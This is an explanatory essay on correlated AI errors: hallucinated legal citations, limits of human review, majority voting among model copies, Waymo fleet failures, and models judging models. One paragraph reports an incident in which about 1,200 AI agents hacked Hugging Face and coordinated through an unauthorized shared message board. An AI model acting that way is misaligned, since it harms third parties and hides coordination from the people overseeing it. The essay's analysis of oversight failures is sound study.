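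The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 were American, and in 885 of those the person responsible was representing themselves. American cases involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that he had naively expected the publicity around the first case to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake.

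The low-prevalence effect doesn't explain these failures well, because the errors were often common. In the New York case *LeTennier*, described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer pleaded that 90% of his citations were accurate. If one citation in ten is fake, looking up ten at random will expose at least one fake about two times in three. Such checks are still necessary with research tools made for lawyers, which hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

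A better explanation is that many of the lawyers never looked the cases up. Even a careful reading of a brief won't reveal an invented case. Charlotin told AFP that legal citations always have the same format, which makes them easy for AI to imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). The same article describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found made-up quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

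Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 of the American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. She found that 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Such firms make up much of the profession, so the figure doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, but these lawyers often have heavy caseloads and nobody to check their work. Many of the lawyers in the cases also hadn't understood that AI tools can make things up. Lack of resources doesn't explain every case, however. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer in a web search.

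These numbers don't give a catch rate, because the database includes only fakes that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that most American decisions come from state trial courts and never appear where Charlotin could easily find them. The database also omits fakes that a clerk removes before filing. The cases show that people catch these errors when they have a reason to look. A lawyer gains a lot by exposing an opponent's invented citations, and a court in Illinois awarded $59,500 to a firm that had done so, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

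### What raises the catch rate

Human review still catches some AI errors. Even the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted some of the wrong ratings, and several changes to the way people review have helped, though most have drawbacks.

One remedy is to show reviewers more errors. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. The researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets. They also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

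The supervisor could try something similar by planting known errors among the real claims. Adding 1,000 faulty claims to 10,000 real ones, of which 1% are wrong, would raise the share of errors in her pile to 10%. In the calculation above, that would lift her catch rate from 28% to 64%, if she adjusted her threshold fully. She would have a tenth more files to read and more good decisions to look at twice. Whether planting works in practice is less certain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates it as a remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening detected no more cancers than having two people read every mammogram. (Two readers help only if the second sees what the first missed.)

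Practice with quick feedback can also improve the reviewer's underlying ability, which is better than lowering the threshold because it need not cause more false alarms. "Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms" reports such a gain for radiologists who trained on test sets and got their results immediately. General training seems to protect reviewers less, since the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and the planted errors still misled them.

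Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but still fairly often. They also liked the most protective designs least, so a company that chose its review software by user satisfaction might well choose a less protective design.

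The order may matter less for doctors. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians got AI advice as either a first or a second opinion, and both groups made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources. But the trial measured overall diagnostic performance, and a method can improve the average while letting more of the AI's errors through.

The display can also help. Steyvers and colleagues' readers did better when the wording matched the model's confidence. For errors that a record can settle, the most effective change is to check the record instead of relying on the reader's impression. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with court records. A lawyer who uses one doesn't have to judge how suspicious a citation looks, because the tool checks whether the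 case is in the records. This won't expose a real case cited for something the court never decided, so somebody still has to read the decision.

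## Do copies of one model fail together?

A reviewer who can correct ten wrong decisions a day will be overwhelmed if 1,000 arrive at once. The average error rate doesn't show whether that can happen, because it doesn't measure whether the program's copies fail together.

On a busy day the insurer might run 50 copies of its claims program. They all have the same weights, and normally the same instructions from the insurer, the same tools (such as a search of policy documents) and the same feeds of outside data (such as flood maps). An update to any of these soon reaches every copy. The copies differ in the claim each is handling, the rest of the context (the text a model can use while it works) and the random sampling of words.

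A fault in anything the copies share can make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. The fault may lie outside the model. For example, if the copies use an incorrect flood map to assess claims, they will reject valid ones even if the model is perfect, and so will human assessors who use the same map.

### Three patterns

Copies can fail together in three ways:

1. *The same input fails everywhere.* Whichever copy receives a particular claim gets it wrong. This makes second opinions from other copies useless, but it doesn't produce a bad day by itself, because each claim normally goes to only one copy.
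2. *One class of inputs fails everywhere.* The copies handle different claims that have something in common, such as a clause about burst pipes, and all misread it. The damage then depends on how many such claims arrive together.
3. *Contagion.* One copy's mistake gets into material that other copies read. For example, a copy writes in a customer's file that the policy has lapsed, and the copies that handle her later claims believe it.

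When AI agents fail together, it can be hard to tell whether the failure spread from one to another or had a common cause. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used a shared message board, which nobody had authorized, to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title.

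When hundreds of agents from one developer misbehave in the same way, their shared training may have inclined each of them to do it, or they may have learned it from each other's messages. Both can be true, since copies with the same weights will probably find the same messages convincing. An investigator could run the agents again without letting them read each other's messages and count how many still misbehaved, but a log of the original incident doesn't contain that comparison.

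### Ten failures a day

Suppose the insurer's program makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets ten of them wrong on average. If each decision fails independently with a probability of 0.001, the standard deviation of the daily count is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 3.2$$

Nearly every day brings between 4 and 16 failures. A day with 30 would come about once in ten thousand years.

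Now suppose the program's only fault is that it misreads the clause about burst pipes. For 99 days nobody claims for a burst pipe. On the hundredth day, a hard frost leads to 1,000 such claims, and the program gets them all wrong.

| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 99.5 |
| Worst day in 100 | about 18 | 1,000 |
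| Chance that a 30-day trial shows no failures | practically zero | about 70% |

The last row may matter most to a buyer. In the shared-failure case, the program will probably look perfect in a month's trial of 300,000 decisions. But the trial samples only 30 days of weather, which is far too few.

The correlation behind this is not large. Between the errors in two decisions made on the same day, it is only about 0.1.

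Whether the bunching does harm depends on how the insurer handles the mistakes. If it pays £500 in compensation for each one, it pays the same over 100 days either way. But if its staff can put right 30 wrong decisions a day, the frost will leave them with more than a month of work, and some customers will have no heating in the meantime. One advantage of bunched failures is that somebody will notice 1,000 angry customers, while ten scattered mistakes a day could go on unnoticed for years.

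### What a vote among copies can achieve

The insurer could give every claim to several copies and take the majority decision. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a common-shock model to calculate how much this helps. With probability $r$, all the copies share a single random draw, so they are either all right or all wrong. Otherwise, each copy errs independently. Either way, each copy has probability $e$ of being wrong.

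Two copies are then both wrong on a share $re + (1-r)e^2$ of cases, which makes the correlation between their errors exactly $r$. A majority vote among $N$ copies, where $N$ is odd, fails with probability

$$re + (1-r)B_N$$

where $B_N$ is the chance that more than half of $N$ independent copies are wrong. If $e$ is below one half, $B_N$ shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. The term $re$ doesn't shrink, so no number of copies can push the failure rate below it.

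With $e$ = 5%, the failures per million decisions are roughly:

| Correlation $r$ | One copy | Vote of 5 | Vote of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 1,160 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 50,000 | 5,070 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 50,000 | 9,950 | 9,000 |
| 0.42 | 50,000 | 21,700 | 21,000 |

At any of the correlations above zero, the insurer gets most of the benefit from the first five copies and almost none from copies beyond the 13th.

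Real copies may not behave like this model, and the correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be. Suppose each copy is wrong 45% of the time on a tenth of the claims and always right on the rest. A vote among very many copies will get nearly every claim right. If each copy is instead wrong 55% of the time on that same tenth, the vote will get nearly all of those claims wrong. A single copy's overall error rate rises only from 4.5% to 5.5%, but the vote's rises from almost zero to about 10%, which is worse than relying on a single copy.

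Anchan and Sen prove limits on this uncertainty. For an error rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the common-shock model gives a floor of 0.7%, but the true floor could be anywhere from zero to 3.1%. An insurer that plans to rely on votes should therefore test the results of voting directly. Voting also works better when there are many possible wrong answers, because copies that err may choose different ones. A decision to approve or reject a claim has only one wrong answer, so all the copies that err choose the same one.

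Some direct evidence suggests that copies do not always fail together. Anchan and Sen gave GPT-OSS-20B 100 arithmetic problems twice each, with a lot of irrelevant text between the instructions and the question. They counted an answer as a failure if the number was wrong or the model left out the final line the instructions asked for, and 59 of the 200 answers failed. Both attempts failed on 12 problems, compared with about nine expected if failures were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.16, which could easily be chance. But most of the failures were missing lines, and a model that omits the line once may well include it the next time. Copies will probably agree much more when an error comes from something the model has learned wrongly.

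### The Six Sigma Agent

Assuming that models make errors independently can produce impressive reliability figures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Lyzr that splits a job into small actions and has five models attempt each one. The majority answer wins, and if the vote is close, the system adds more models, up to 13. The researchers claim that models that are each wrong 5% of the time can together make only 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of a manufacturing method called Six Sigma. That would make the system 14,700 times as reliable as one of its models.

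Running one model with different random seeds doesn't make its errors independent. A seed is the number that starts off a program's random choices, and changing it affects only which words the model happens to pick. If the model's weights give it a 95% chance of misreading a clause, about 12 of 13 runs will misread it.

According to their appendix, Patel and colleagues calculated their failure rates from the binomial formula instead of counting failures. The formula assumes that failures are independent. Testing a rate of 3.4 per million would require checking millions of actions.

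The formula doesn't give 3.4 errors per million in any case. It gives about 1 for 13 models and 33 for nine, while the paper gives 80 for nine. It also assumes that the system always uses all 13 models, but the real one stops at five if the vote is clear. Even with independent errors, at least four of those five models would be wrong on about 30 actions in a million. If they gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it without consulting more models.

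Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors, reporting a correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 with more random sampling, and 0.08 with models from different developers. But their own formula for correlated errors, the common-shock formula, gives about 4,000 errors per million at 0.08, as in the table above. That is still a worthwhile improvement, at about a twelfth as many errors as a single model makes.

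They nevertheless conclude that a vote of 11 models could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target. This is an algebra error, because the expression they use equals one minus the tolerable correlation. In fact, 11 models would miss the target even if their errors were independent, and 13 models could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

One of the paper's observations also fits poorly with independent errors. The vote was close enough to call in more models on about 11% of actions. If each model erred independently 5% of the time, five models should split three to two on only about 2% of actions. Perhaps the errors clustered on certain actions, or the models were wrong more than 5% of the time. Some of the disagreements may also have been between acceptable answers. Patel and colleagues accept that voting can't correct an error that all the models share, but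 they leave such errors out of their headline figure.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

Driverless taxis offer better evidence of shared failure in real use, because the cars in a fleet run much the same software and regulators can demand records. Shared failures add up the same way in driverless taxis as in chatbots, although the two systems work differently.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car stopped and requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed.

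This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm, among 829 cars that had been in the affected area. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates how many happened because traffic lights were out.

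*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

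Each car's request for help was reasonable, but too many cars asked the same remote staff at once. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually get two. If requests rise to 12 a minute, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes. If the company doubles its fleet without hiring more staff, the next power cut will bring 24 requests a minute, and the queue will grow seven times as fast. SFMTA similarly argues that the risk increases with the size of the fleet.

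A claims program that refers doubtful cases to a supervisor has the same weakness. Referral is a sensible safeguard on an ordinary day, but after a hard frost every copy may send her its burst-pipe claims at once.

### One repair for every copy

Waymo's trouble with school buses came from its driving software. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo explains what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator.

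The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo listed all 3,067 vehicles with the software as defective. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

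An incident with one car is therefore evidence about all the others, which is much less true of human drivers. NHTSA opened its investigation after a report of a single Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. The Independent's *Waymo now under federal investigation* reports that the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

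Shared software also makes repair much faster. Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Nobody could retrain that many human drivers in 12 days and expect them all to follow the new rule. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came upon a flooded road, and the company made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers two generations of the driving system.

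But a repair that reaches every car may not work. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that, according to the Austin school district, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the update was complete. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that NHTSA later began to examine whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

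At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so human drivers made the same mistake there without sharing any software.

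A company can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few copies first. If an update introduces the insurer's fault with burst pipes, and only 5% of the copies have it when the frost comes, about 50 claims will go wrong instead of 1,000. The insurer can also compare the old and new versions' decisions on similar claims. However, a one-week trial has only about a 7% chance of including the frost. If the week is mild, the update will seem safe, and every copy will have it by the time the pipes burst.

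Waymo's experience suggests that this limitation is real. The company seems to have introduced the faulty software gradually, since it was released on 20 August and reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. The first incident Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when most of the cars already had the software.

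## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

An insurer that worries about copies failing together could buy a second claims program from another developer. The two models would have different weights, so a flaw left by one developer's training might not appear in the other model. But both developers may have trained on much of the same text, and a confusing claim may cause errors in both programs.

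Two models can get the same question wrong but give different answers. Some studies count all the questions that both models get wrong, while others count only those where both give the same wrong answer.

### How often wrong answers match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

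| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, usually 10 |
| Wrong answers that matched | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 97.5% | 100% |

They also asked 20 models to rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Job fit is a matter of opinion, though, so some of those differences may not be errors.

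Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between these two models.

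### Which pairs match most

To see what distinguishes the pairs that match most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a pair's matching rate from its features. For Helm it is roughly

$$\text{matching rate} = 0.602 + 0.022\,s + 0.055\,z_1 + 0.054\,z_2 + 0.026\,z_1 z_2$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the models have the same developer and 0 otherwise, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the equation predicts 60%. It predicts 74% if both are one standard deviation above average and 52% if both are one standard deviation below. A shared developer adds only about two percentage points.

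On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about seven points to the rate at which two models matched, and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added about eight. Models of similar size also matched more often. Accuracy mattered less there. The equation predicts a match rate of 45% for two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy, 39% for two models one below, and 38% for one of each. So part of accuracy's effect comes from the two models being about equally accurate rather than highly accurate.

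These features explained 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face. The estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the 2,485 pairs on Helm come from only 71 models, and one unusual model affects 70 pairs.

### Correcting for accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, but it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the measure so that only matching answers count as agreement. The adapted measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its top choice.

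For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The total is the chance that answers sampled from the two models would match, and its average over all questions is the observed agreement. If every question has $k$ options, and the models give average probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the right one, the expected agreement is

$$c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

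The last step is the same as in error consistency.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and completely sure of every answer. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. Suppose also that both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%, and that they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. Their observed agreement is then 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.31.

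Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models, both overall and within individual subjects.

### When one model marks another

Researchers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. If the two share errors, the marks will be wrong. Suppose a judge model and a second model answer the same 100 questions:

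| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 65 | 5 |
| **Model wrong** | 15 | 15 |

The model's true score is 70. If the judge uses its own answers as the key, it gives the model 65 marks for the questions both got right, plus one for each wrong answer they share. If a third of the 15 joint errors match, the model gains five marks. These offset the five it lost on questions that it got right and the judge got wrong, so its score is still 70. If 60% match, it gains nine marks and scores 74.

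Kim and colleagues scored models this way, using the most accurate model from each developer as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer. They underrated stronger models, which lost marks for right answers to questions the judge got wrong.

The bias also appears when judges mark answers written in the model's own words. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After controlling for accuracy, they found a correlation between score and similarity of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

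### Some wrong answers are more tempting

The random baseline in the first table assumes that wrong options are equally attractive, as does CAPA, but most test writers try to include at least one that looks right. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and people who get it wrong choose them 75%, 15% and 10% of the time. Two people who have never met will then give the same wrong answer with probability

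$$0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.60$$

This equals the rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM, but it arises without any shared training. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that accurate models may more often pick wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

People also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations will develop, people who answered wrongly tended to choose the same wrong option. The test's designers deliberately made the wrong options tempting, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

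Models also share errors on questions without answer options, so tempting options can't explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities. Across four sets of questions, the errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Using different models therefore made the errors less correlated, but much of the error was still shared.

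### Using other models as the baseline

A fairer baseline would reflect how likely models are to choose each wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou of the Australian National University estimated this from the behaviour of other models. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they compared every attempt by one with every attempt by the other, giving up to 25 comparisons per question.

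Their measure starts with the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong. The observed rate is the share of these in which both gave the same wrong answer. If the models' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the expected rate is

$$\frac{e_1 e_2}{e_1 + e_2 - e_1 e_2} \times h$$

The fraction is the chance that both models would be wrong, given that at least one is, if they failed independently. The second part, $h$, is how often two of the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question match, averaged over questions. The last step is again the same as in error consistency.

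For example, suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time, and half of the other models' wrong answers match. The expected rate is 0.09/0.51 × 0.5, or about 0.09. If both models are wrong in 20% of comparisons, at least one is wrong in 40%. If they give the same wrong answer in 12%, the observed rate is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30, and the score is about 0.23.

Across the ten benchmarks, pairs of models typically scored about 0.14. Some shared error therefore remained when the baseline allowed for tempting answers, but it is hard to say what the 0.14 represents.

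The correction can remove real shared errors from the score. Suppose all 38 models learned the same myths from the same websites and give the myth whenever they get a question wrong. Then $h$ is 1, so the baseline predicts that any two wrong answers will match. If the models also fail independently, every pair will score zero despite their shared misconceptions. The score measures only how much more a pair has in common than other models do.

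The correction also treats every question as equally hard, because it uses each model's overall error rate. If two models both fail mostly on the hard questions, their score will be above zero even if they have nothing else in common. Part of a positive score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a fault of the models.

### Can difficulty explain the rest?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried to remove the effect of difficulty as well. They used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues (Garg co-wrote both studies). They gave each model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, and used these to predict how often two models would agree. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

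This could mean that models from different developers err almost independently once difficulty is taken into account. But the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model fails because of a shared weakness is just counted as hard. When they fitted the equation to OpenAI's models alone, even those models' errors seemed nearly independent. The correlation between those errors reappeared as the researchers added other developers' models, because some questions that had looked hard turned out to be hard only for OpenAI's models.

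The same could be true of all current models together. If they share a blind spot, there is no other kind of model to reveal it. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. They also prove that for any pattern of joint failures, some sufficiently detailed baseline makes the failures look independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models used as judges and attributes the largest pattern in their errors, which accounts for about 29% of the variation, mainly to item difficulty. It bases this on a correlation of 0.99 between the pattern and the number of judges who got each item wrong. But a blind spot shared by most of the judges would produce the same figure, so the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

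Human answers could provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models, as they did for the Dutch word puzzles, but the measure would be imperfect because people and models can repeat the same myth. An insurer choosing between programs doesn't need a baseline. It only needs to know how often two programs get the same claim wrong, and it can count that on its own claims. The corrections matter to someone who wants to know why the programs fail together, or whether they will do so on different cases.

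### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent errors come from faulty answer keys, as in the airline tasks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face figures above. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 of its more than 12,000 questions. On most of these the models' answers varied, but on seven questions at least 36 models chose the same one. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

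Faulty keys can also make it look as if better models share more errors. Suppose 3% of a test's four-option questions have a wrong option marked as correct. Two models fail independently and choose at random among the wrong options. The table shows how often their answers would match on questions where both are marked wrong:

| True accuracy of each model | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
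| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% |

With a perfect answer key, the figure would be 33% in every row. Weak models make so many real mistakes that the faulty questions barely affect the figure. For strong models, most of the joint "errors" are right answers marked wrong. This could explain some of the rise with accuracy on Helm. Researchers studying the most accurate models should check the questions that all the models fail before drawing conclusions about shared error.

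However, faulty answer keys can't account for most of the matching errors among weaker models. In Bradley's data, both models in a typical pair were marked wrong on about 4,600 of the same questions, and he regards questions with faulty keys as exceptions. An audit of the Fermi estimates found possible faults in 5.5% of the reference answers, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that removing those answers changed the average error on each question by only about 5%.

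### Choosing models that differ

Because a different developer is no guarantee of different errors, a buyer needs another way to find models that fail separately. Tieman and Markou proposed comparing how models write. They collected 50 responses from each of their 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to see how much the responses had in common. Let $C(x)$ be the compressed size of response $x$, and $C(xy)$ the size when the program compresses $x$ and $y$ together. The distance between them is

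$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If each response compresses to 600 bytes and the two together to 900, the distance is 0.5. If they had nothing in common, the two together would compress to about 1,200 bytes and the distance would be 1.

Some of this distance only reflects which characters the models use, for instance because one uses more bullet points. To remove that part, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones couldn't predict. They call the result generative-process diversity because they take it as a sign of how differently two models produce text.

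Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors on the benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.22 (plausible range −0.31 to −0.12) after adjustment for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Similarity in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors.

A measure based on ordinary writing is related to errors on unrelated tests, which is encouraging, but the relationship is weak. It also depends on the shuffling step. Under the original compression distance, more distant pairs tended to share slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable. A buyer with a few hundred marked cases would do better to count joint failures directly.

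### Possible causes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious possible explanation for shared mistakes. If most developers train on the same encyclopedias and websites, their models will probably learn the same errors and have the same gaps. The pattern of errors sometimes fits this. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items. If the models failed independently, each would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors. But the models may also have failed together because some scripts are obscure, and no study here compares models trained on different data while keeping everything else the same.

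Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared gaps in knowledge among 24 fairly small models. Models that lack the same piece of knowledge should fail together on every question that needs it. But the largest such pattern, beyond overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. One small Llama model chose "A" in 81% of its replies, which made it look knowledgeable on questions whose answer was "A". When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. A faint pattern remained under stricter marking, but it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. Ali didn't test whether common training data made those pairs fail together.

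There is a little more evidence about *similar post-training*, the later stages in which developers train models to follow instructions and please users. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word choices, such as a colour or a dance. It traced the gap between a model with conventional choices and one with unusually divergent choices to post-training. Those choices had no right answer, so the result may not apply to errors.

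*Training on other models' output* could pass mistakes directly from one model to another. To limit this effect, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, but developers can also train on the output of each other's models. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers and found that the stronger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. The experiment measured improvement, not whether the stronger models picked up the weaker models' mistakes.

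Architecture is easier to examine because developers of open models publish it. In Kim and colleagues' regression, having the same architecture was associated with more shared errors, although models with the same architecture often have the same ancestor too. In a preliminary check, Goel and colleagues found that Mamba, an alternative to the design behind most language models, may not be different enough to make errors more diverse.

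The last proposal is that *models converge as they become more accurate*. There is good evidence that accuracy and similarity rise together, but any of the causes above could explain why. The questions strong models still fail could also have more tempting wrong answers or faulty answer keys. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty being the whole explanation. So far, researchers know much more about which kinds of models share errors than about why they do.

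### Are newer models more alike?

Newer models are usually more accurate, so the results on accuracy are evidence that models are converging over time, but only indirect evidence, because they compare stronger and weaker models from largely the same period. When Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features in the Hugging Face data, a model's generation made almost no difference, about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation. Their data include no models from 2026.

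Recent studies mostly find that models agree with each other more than they used to, though the studies usually don't measure agreement on errors. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the passages that models and people marked in texts. Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement between models and human readers rose almost as fast, but levelled off at about the level of agreement between two readers. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which used models to measure qualities of documents such as how specific the language is, also found that frontier models from different providers agreed more than earlier ones, although they still disagreed substantially.

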